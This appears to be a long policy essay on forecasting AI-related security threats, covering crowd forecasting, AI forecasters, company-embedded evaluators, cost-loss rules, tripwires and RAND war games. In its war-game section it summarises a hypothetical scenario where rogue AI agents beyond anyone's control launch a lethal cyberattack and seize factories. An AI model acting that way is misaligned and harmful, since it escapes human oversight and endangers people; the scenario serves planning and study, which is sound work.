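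Red teams ask people to play the rival. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that China specialists missed DeepSeek partly because they didn't imagine its engineers taking a different route. The engineers had weaker chips, so they wrote software tailored to those chips. Programmers had known how to do this for decades but had mostly stopped because faster chips kept arriving. A red team of a few American engineers, given the same chips and told to catch up, might have thought of it within a week. Red teams fail when the players know too little about the rival and make the choices they would make for themselves.

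Scenarios help officials think about futures they would otherwise ignore. In July 2026, the British government's science office published five AI scenarios for 2030, ranging from disappointing progress to a take-off with large economic effects (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). A minister can test a policy against all five, but scenarios don't show which future is most likely, and a vivid one may seem more probable than it is. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes a review that found robust evidence for judgment-based forecasting and statistical prediction but little for scenarios. The reviewer treated this as a reason for caution, because people who work with scenarios have shown little interest in testing them.

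War games add people who react to each other. They can reveal, for example, that two ministries each expect the other to call the power companies, which a probability estimate would not show. But one game follows only one path, and its ending is not a forecast. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using AI to run many games and look for common themes. This would be cheap and probably useful, though a thousand games played by the same model would share that model's assumptions.

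Net assessment compares the long-term strengths and weaknesses of two sides. For the power-company question, analysts would use it to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same improvement in AI, a question the table splits between two rows. The method is slow, and its conclusions are often too broad to score.

### Crowd forecasting inside governments

The American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market from 2010 until its funding ran out in 2020. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then returned it to IARPA, which decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job.

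Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals why the market had failed to catch on, and counted each answer under every explanation it fitted. Sixty percent of the answers concerned bureaucratic politics. Analysts gained nothing professionally from using the market, which gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior analyst's. Some interviewees thought middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes.

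Of the 25 interviewees, 56 percent mentioned decision makers' lack of interest. One said that most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Another thought the market's supporters had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Forty-eight percent said people didn't know how well the method worked. One interviewee hadn't used forecasting platforms as an analyst because he thought of them as a hobby for bored colleagues. "I truly did not know it was valuable at all," he said. Only two interviewees complained that the method was hard to use, and two that it was hard to understand.

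Many interviewees thought the prediction market needed a powerful supporter, such as an under secretary who insisted on seeing the crowd's forecast. The interviews suggest that a better website would not have saved it. Sixty percent of interviewees would have required analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, but others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. All the interviewees already knew about crowd forecasting, so they may not have spoken for the many analysts who had never heard of it. The sceptics also had a point about the evidence, since Mandel disputes the finding that the market was more accurate than ordinary reports.

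Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, started in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast such things as covid rates, Arctic sea ice and the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Within a year, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November 2021 the number of forecasts had reached 19,000.

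Cosmic Bazaar differs from the American market in ways that probably helped. It isn't confined to a classified network, so many more officials can join. Participants state a probability instead of trading shares, which Ciocca and colleagues recommend because markets can reward good timing as well as good judgment. It ranks people by accuracy but gives them no prize. Ciocca and colleagues support their description of its results as "amazing" only with numbers of users and forecasts, and the American market had plenty of users too. They give no accuracy score and no example of a minister who changed a decision because of it.

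The American effort closest to this debate was INFER, which opened to the public in February 2022 with questions about AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. INFER and Cosmic Bazaar arranged to put some of the same questions to both crowds and look for disagreements and early warnings. RAND later took over INFER and has now closed it. By then, according to RAND, 3,433 forecasters had made 200,901 forecasts, and the platform had scored 298 questions. In 2022, the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave an average chance of 74 percent that the American government would adopt such a platform within five to ten years. That could still happen, but the closure makes it less likely.

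*Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, urges the director of national intelligence to try crowd forecasting again. It notes that the earlier tournaments asked many questions in quick succession because they were meant to measure the crowd's accuracy. A new programme could ask fewer and spend more time finding out which questions officials need answered.

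### How good are AI forecasters?

Software can now do some of this work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model inside a program that gives it search tools and instructions for its research. The program often combines several answers into one probability.

The best of these systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions about public events. In autumn 2025, superforecasters still led the best model on the ForecastBench test by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected a tie in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system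 from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The human scores in this comparison come from 2024, and the Institute had to adjust for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams. It also argues that the answers to many of the questions are easy to look up, and that a model may copy the market price it has been shown. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found support for the objection about copying. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August, including the superforecasters, none had clearly beaten the market prices they were given.

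*FutureEval Spring Results* reports a Metaculus test that avoids some of these problems. The test compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 new questions between January and April 2026, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a margin small enough to be luck, compared with 20 points a year earlier. If the professionals gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question an 80 percent chance, bots that gave it 79 percent would trail by about 1.25 points, and bots that gave it 65 percent would trail by about 20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The models behind the bots have improved since then.

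None of this tests a forecast like the one about power companies. That question runs for two years, much of the evidence is secret, and there is no market price for a model to use. Metaculus also told its own bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time", so good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This was sound advice in the tournament, where two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", but it suits politics better than AI. An agency that used the same instructions to forecast AI progress would build in the habit that may have made superforecasters underestimate it in 2022.

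*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found no AI system that could reliably forecast wars or coups. One difficulty is that collections of past conflicts often contain only dozens or hundreds of cases, whereas weather forecasters can learn from countless ordinary storms. The other is that individuals act on impulse or hide their plans. Long-range models also tend to predict what everyone already knows, for example that Niger will be less stable than Denmark.

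Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in using AI to follow many risk indicators at once and work out what might happen just after a shock, especially in places that few analysts watch. They compare this to tracking dry wood and predicting a fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match. They recommend that Britain and the United States first collect better data, then give analysts a set of separate models, and only later attempt one large simulation.

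The language models on ForecastBench have improved a great deal since that report, but better reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. Brenner, who doubts that AI will end strategic surprise, explains why those facts are often unavailable: laws limit what agencies may collect, secrecy rules keep them from combining what they have, and an enemy can use its own AI to feed false information to the agencies' AI. In the power-company example, these problems would affect access and intent most. A state that had stolen a model would try to leave no record of the theft.

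AI could still greatly reduce analysts' routine work. It could reread the evidence on all four factors every night and alert an analyst to any changes. People could then spend their time on the evidence that a computer can't access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the missing evidence is inside AI companies, and since autumn 2026 a few outsiders have been able to see it. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential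 information and ask for delays.

These evaluators could provide warning months before a model's release. They might learn that a company already has a model that passes the power-company test, or that its researchers have found a much cheaper way to train one. METR's report on Anthropic has already led several well-known forecasters to expect automated AI research sooner.

Anthropic compares METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while evaluators are there by invitation and have no duty to warn a government. If OpenAI asks for a two-month delay, the time horizon could grow by about 40 percent before anyone outside reads the report. Evaluators who work in a company's offices every day may also come to share its views.

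Redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic also cause problems for forecasters. Evaluators could partly solve this by publishing probabilities. A forecast such as "a 70 percent chance that this company will have a model that passes within six months" reveals much less than a test score, which may give away a trade secret. Outsiders could later check these forecasts and learn how much to trust the evaluators.

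Even perfect information about capability would not settle the power-company question. In the table, disagreement about capability changes the overall forecast by only five points. Evaluators could help more by examining how well a company guards its models, because theft is one route to access. Evaluators can say little about defence or intent, and no comparable evaluators are known to work inside Chinese developers.

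### Keeping score without rewarding easy questions

A forecast for the end of 2028 produces one score, in 2029 at the earliest. Analysts can't learn much from that, so they also need related questions that close within months, such as whether a downloadable model will pass part of the test by June. Regular scores can then show whether someone is overconfident or always late. Even brief feedback can help. Friedman's officials improved slightly after reading for two minutes about other people's overconfidence.

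But analysts who are scored may choose easy questions. Suppose one analyst forecasts only events with a 5 percent chance of happening, and another forecasts events with a 40 percent chance. If both judge these chances perfectly, the first can expect a Brier score of about 0.05 and the second 0.24. The second analyst's score is five times worse only because the questions were harder. A manager who promoted people by raw score would therefore favor analysts who forecast rare events.

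Comparing people only on the same questions removes most of this unfairness. Metaculus scores each forecaster against the others who answered, and RAND's archive ranks people by a relative Brier score for the same reason. But this doesn't help if all the questions are easy. Organisers like questions about share prices and official statistics because they are simple to resolve. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves more varied and difficult questions automatically, which would reduce the work of asking them. Ciocca and colleagues also propose letting policymakers submit questions, with an editor to fix the wording.

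The forecasts for intent and defence are conditional on a state gaining access, so nobody can score them if no state does by 2028. An agency that counted only scored forecasts would then give its analysts no credit for working on those two factors, even though defence was the second most important thing to research. Managers will have to judge some of that work by reading the analysts' reasoning.

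## How sure must a warning be before governments act on it?

In the power-company example, the forecasters put the chance that some state other than the United States and China would have a working AI tool for attacking the grid by the end of 2028 at 18 percent. Whether an official should act on that number or wait until the forecasters are surer depends on what action the official is considering.

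### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it loses L with a probability of p, or p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. People should take it whenever the forecast probability of that loss is above 10 percent.

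Suppose a country could expect $10 billion of damage if a hostile state had the AI tool, and officials are considering three measures. The numbers are illustrative, and each row covers the case where officials take only that measure.

| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise running the grid by hand and keep offline backups | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | 2% |
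| Replace the oldest control equipment | $1.2 billion | $6 billion | 20% |
| Sabotage the foreign programmes under suspicion | $6 billion, mostly from expected retaliation | $10 billion | 60% |

At 18 percent, the drills prevent $900 million of damage on average and cost $100 million. The sabotage prevents $1.8 billion on average and costs $6 billion. The same forecast therefore justifies the drills but not the sabotage. Governments can also easily stop the drills if the danger fades, but they can't undo sabotage.

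The most pessimistic and most optimistic inputs to that forecast gave 49 and 3 percent. Both are above 2 percent and below 60, so two analysts who disagree that much should still give the same advice about the drills and the sabotage, and their disagreement matters only for the equipment.

### Where the rule breaks down

Richardson, in *Predictability and Economic Value*, accepts that the cost-loss model has "a number of obvious limitations", and AI brings out several.

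If the possible loss is enormous, the rule can justify almost any precaution. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output. A $100 billion precaution would then be worth taking if the chance of catastrophe were above one in 1,000. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 for an event that has never happened, yet the decision depends on the difference. Some precautions could also cause a catastrophe themselves. Bombing a rival's data centres might prevent a disaster, or it might start a nuclear war.

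The rule also relies on averages. A farmer decides hundreds of times whether to protect crops from frost, so good and bad luck even out. A government may face the loss of its power grid only once, so it could sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure their homes.

A precaution can make a threat more likely if a rival state responds to it. If one government speeds up its military AI programme for fear of another's, the second may speed up too, leaving both with the danger they were trying to avoid. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from the standard model of this problem, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Officials should count such reactions among the drawbacks of a precaution, but they are the hardest drawbacks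 to estimate.

### When preparation takes years

The rule assumes that officials can take a precaution as soon as they decide to. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca dealt with slower precautions when he considered how soon organisations should prepare for a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. An organisation needs to know how long its data must stay secret (x), how long it will take to switch to new encryption (y), and how long it will be before someone can break the old kind (z). It is already late if

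x + y > z

Suppose a foreign ministry must keep its cables secret for 20 years, expects someone to break its encryption in 15, and needs five years to replace that encryption. If it starts now, a cable sent on the last day before the switch must stay secret until year 25, but an adversary who records it can read it in year 15. To protect every cable, the ministry should have started ten years ago. A retailer with the same equipment could wait eight years before starting, because its payment records need to stay secret for only two years.

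Nobody knows z, and new findings can shrink it suddenly, as those of December 2026 may have done for some methods. The ministry can still decide without an exact date, by comparing the chance that someone will break the encryption within 25 years with a cost-loss threshold. An expert who thinks a break is most likely in 30 years might still put that chance at one in three.

Most preparations against AI don't involve old secrets, so the decision to act depends on whether the work will take longer than the danger takes to arrive. Suppose replacing the control equipment takes three years, and analysts see a 30 percent chance that a hostile state will have a working tool three years from now. Officials can start today or wait until six months before that date, when we assume they would know for certain whether the state will have the tool.

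If they start today, they spend $1.2 billion and prevent $1.8 billion of damage on average, a gain of $600 million. If they wait, they spend nothing in the 70 percent of cases where no tool appears. In the other 30 percent, they have time for only a sixth of the work, which costs $200 million and prevents perhaps $1 billion of damage. Waiting therefore gains them 30 percent of $800 million, or $240 million, on average. Starting today is worth more than twice as much, even though the warning will probably turn out to be a false alarm. But if the work took only six months, they should wait, because they would pay only if the tool appeared and would gain $1.44 billion on average.

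In the CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks. They concede that early rules will have to rely mostly on projections, and that heavy-handed ones could stifle innovation. But they think a disaster could set AI back by decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power.

### Planning for the worst case

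Chorev and Predd want leaders to plan for the most challenging forms AI might take. Planning takes far fewer resources than acting, so governments need little certainty to begin. They expect some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today to look obvious in hindsight, and a government that has already worked out the details can use them sooner. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, defend RAND's own work on similar grounds. They accept that AGI's timing is uncertain, but think that anyone who assumes it isn't coming risks being "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrives.

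CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day scenario exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, its paper on the exercise, recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios.

Assessing a scenario takes few resources, but addressing it can be expensive. There is also more than one worst case, and preparing for one can make another more likely. An official who most fears falling behind China will want to speed up American AI, while one who most fears losing control of AI will want to slow it down.

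Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks that planners exaggerate the first danger. He argues that a country with nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion by a rival that had AGI, so he sees less reason for "costly or extreme policy measures" to avoid coming second. In the cost-loss rule, his argument lowers the estimated loss, L, which raises the probability at which such measures make sense. Accepting it doesn't require believing that AGI is far off.

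### Measures nobody would regret

In September 2025, about 80 people met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI, including two members of Congress and researchers from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive but largely agreed on "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful across a wide range of futures. The policy options that came out of the meeting include independent government testing, war games, a coordination centre for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, and secure channels for companies to report incidents without fear of an unclear or punitive response.

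A true no-regrets measure is worth taking even if the danger never appears, so it requires no minimum confidence in the warning. Updating a power company's software qualifies, because ordinary criminals attack power companies too. The coordination centre probably doesn't qualify, because its staff would have little to do if AI progress stopped. "Low-regrets" would be a more accurate name for much of the list.

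Measures that are easy to agree on may be too weak. Mueller, discussing how to protect AI developers from attack, notes that a defence with some weak points may be worth little, because the attacker can target them. Protecting everything is expensive, and the defender pays most of the cost up front. A government could adopt every item on the Federation's list and still have a grid that is easy to attack.

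The participants broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. That is right for plans, which take few resources to make and are easy to change. But uncertainty can be a reason to delay large, irreversible measures, since another year of evidence may show that they are unnecessary. Measures that would take too long if started later are an exception.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is an indicator level that triggers a response agreed in advance, and it would suit the decision on whether to replace the control equipment. The forecast is 18 percent, just below the 20 percent at which replacement becomes worthwhile. If a model that anyone can download gets halfway through the power-company test by June 2027, the forecast rises to 27 percent. If no model does, it falls to 12 percent and the money can go elsewhere. Congress could approve the funds now on condition that a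 model gets that far, so officials would not have to argue for the money again during a busy week in July.

Existing proposals are looser than this. Egan and colleagues want officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements "prove inadequate". They don't say how to measure inadequacy, so officials could argue indefinitely about whether that point has been reached. The LessWrong memo *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* advises people who work on AI policy to decide in detail what they will do when AI suddenly becomes the world's most important issue, as covid did in 2020. According to its introduction, some people found plans inspired by the memo very helpful after the Hugging Face attack. A checklist like this speeds up a response but doesn't commit anyone to it.

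A tripwire can also fail to go off if a state steals a powerful model while the downloadable ones still fail the test, or go off too early if a developer trains a model on that test. A binding response prevents officials from using what they have learned since they agreed to it. It seems sensible to make minor responses automatic and, for major ones, to require officials to decide by a fixed date once the tripwire goes off.

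The most dangerous kind of tripwire is one that triggers an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a balance they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that brings it close to dominance. The threat is meant to deter them all from trying.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr argues that this would not work. AI improves in many small, uneven steps, so there is no obvious level of progress at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A country that moved fast enough might also become too strong to attack before its rival was ready. Each side would watch the other with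 near-paranoia and could start a war by misreading what it saw.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and above all make their societies harder to damage. He admits the countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His case also depends on AI progress staying gradual. If one side came to believe that a single breakthrough would decide everything, it might attack anyway.

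### The price of a false alarm

A government that follows the cost-loss rule will raise many false alarms, and it should accept them. If a drill is worth holding whenever a danger has more than a 2 percent chance of occurring, officials could hold drills for 20 different dangers that each have a 5 percent chance. They should expect one of the 20 to occur, and the public might remember the other 19 drills as mistakes.

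The loss of trust is a real cost. If power companies drill for nothing, they may ignore the next warning. Suppose each false alarm does F of damage in this way. Officials then pay C whatever happens, and F as well if the danger doesn't appear, so the threshold becomes

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

If F is $500 million, the threshold for the drills rises from 2 to 11 percent. If F is $1 billion, the threshold rises to just over 18 percent, and the drills are no longer worth holding.

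Nobody can measure F precisely, but officials can reduce it. They can publish the probability and say at the start that the danger will probably not appear. They can also design the drills to prepare companies for storms, so that the companies benefit even if the danger never appears.

A false alarm about AI can do harm beyond the loss of trust. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models took tools away from defenders and, if the government had overstated the danger, improved safety little. A false alarm about a rival's progress could be worse, because the rival might react to the government's response by starting a real programme.

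### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has been running games in which players advise a president during an AI crisis. In each "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, often playing senior members of the National Security Council. Halfway through, the situation changes, usually for the worse. According to Girven, who works on the project, RAND had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios by October 2025.

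Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six sessions that began with intelligence agencies warning that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already achieved AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give AI companies access to government data, even classified data.

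They wanted to know whether the technical claims were true, but they also disagreed about what the country stood to lose. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Better forecasts of when AGI would arrive would not have settled this, because the two groups disagreed about the size of the loss (L) as well as its probability (p).

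*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of another scenario. It opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible until a week later in the game, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

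The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first to protect places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. A government could hardly do both. Uncertainty about further attacks made players more aggressive, which is worrying because wrongly blaming China could have made an enemy of the partner they most needed.

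Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications. In every session, they wanted officials to have set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before the crisis. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

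Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In one session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, so the results are weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. The players also faced an attack that had already happened, so their wish for better preparation doesn't show that they would have paid for it beforehand, based on an 18 percent forecast.

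RAND's later biological scenario drew 119 players over ten sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak.
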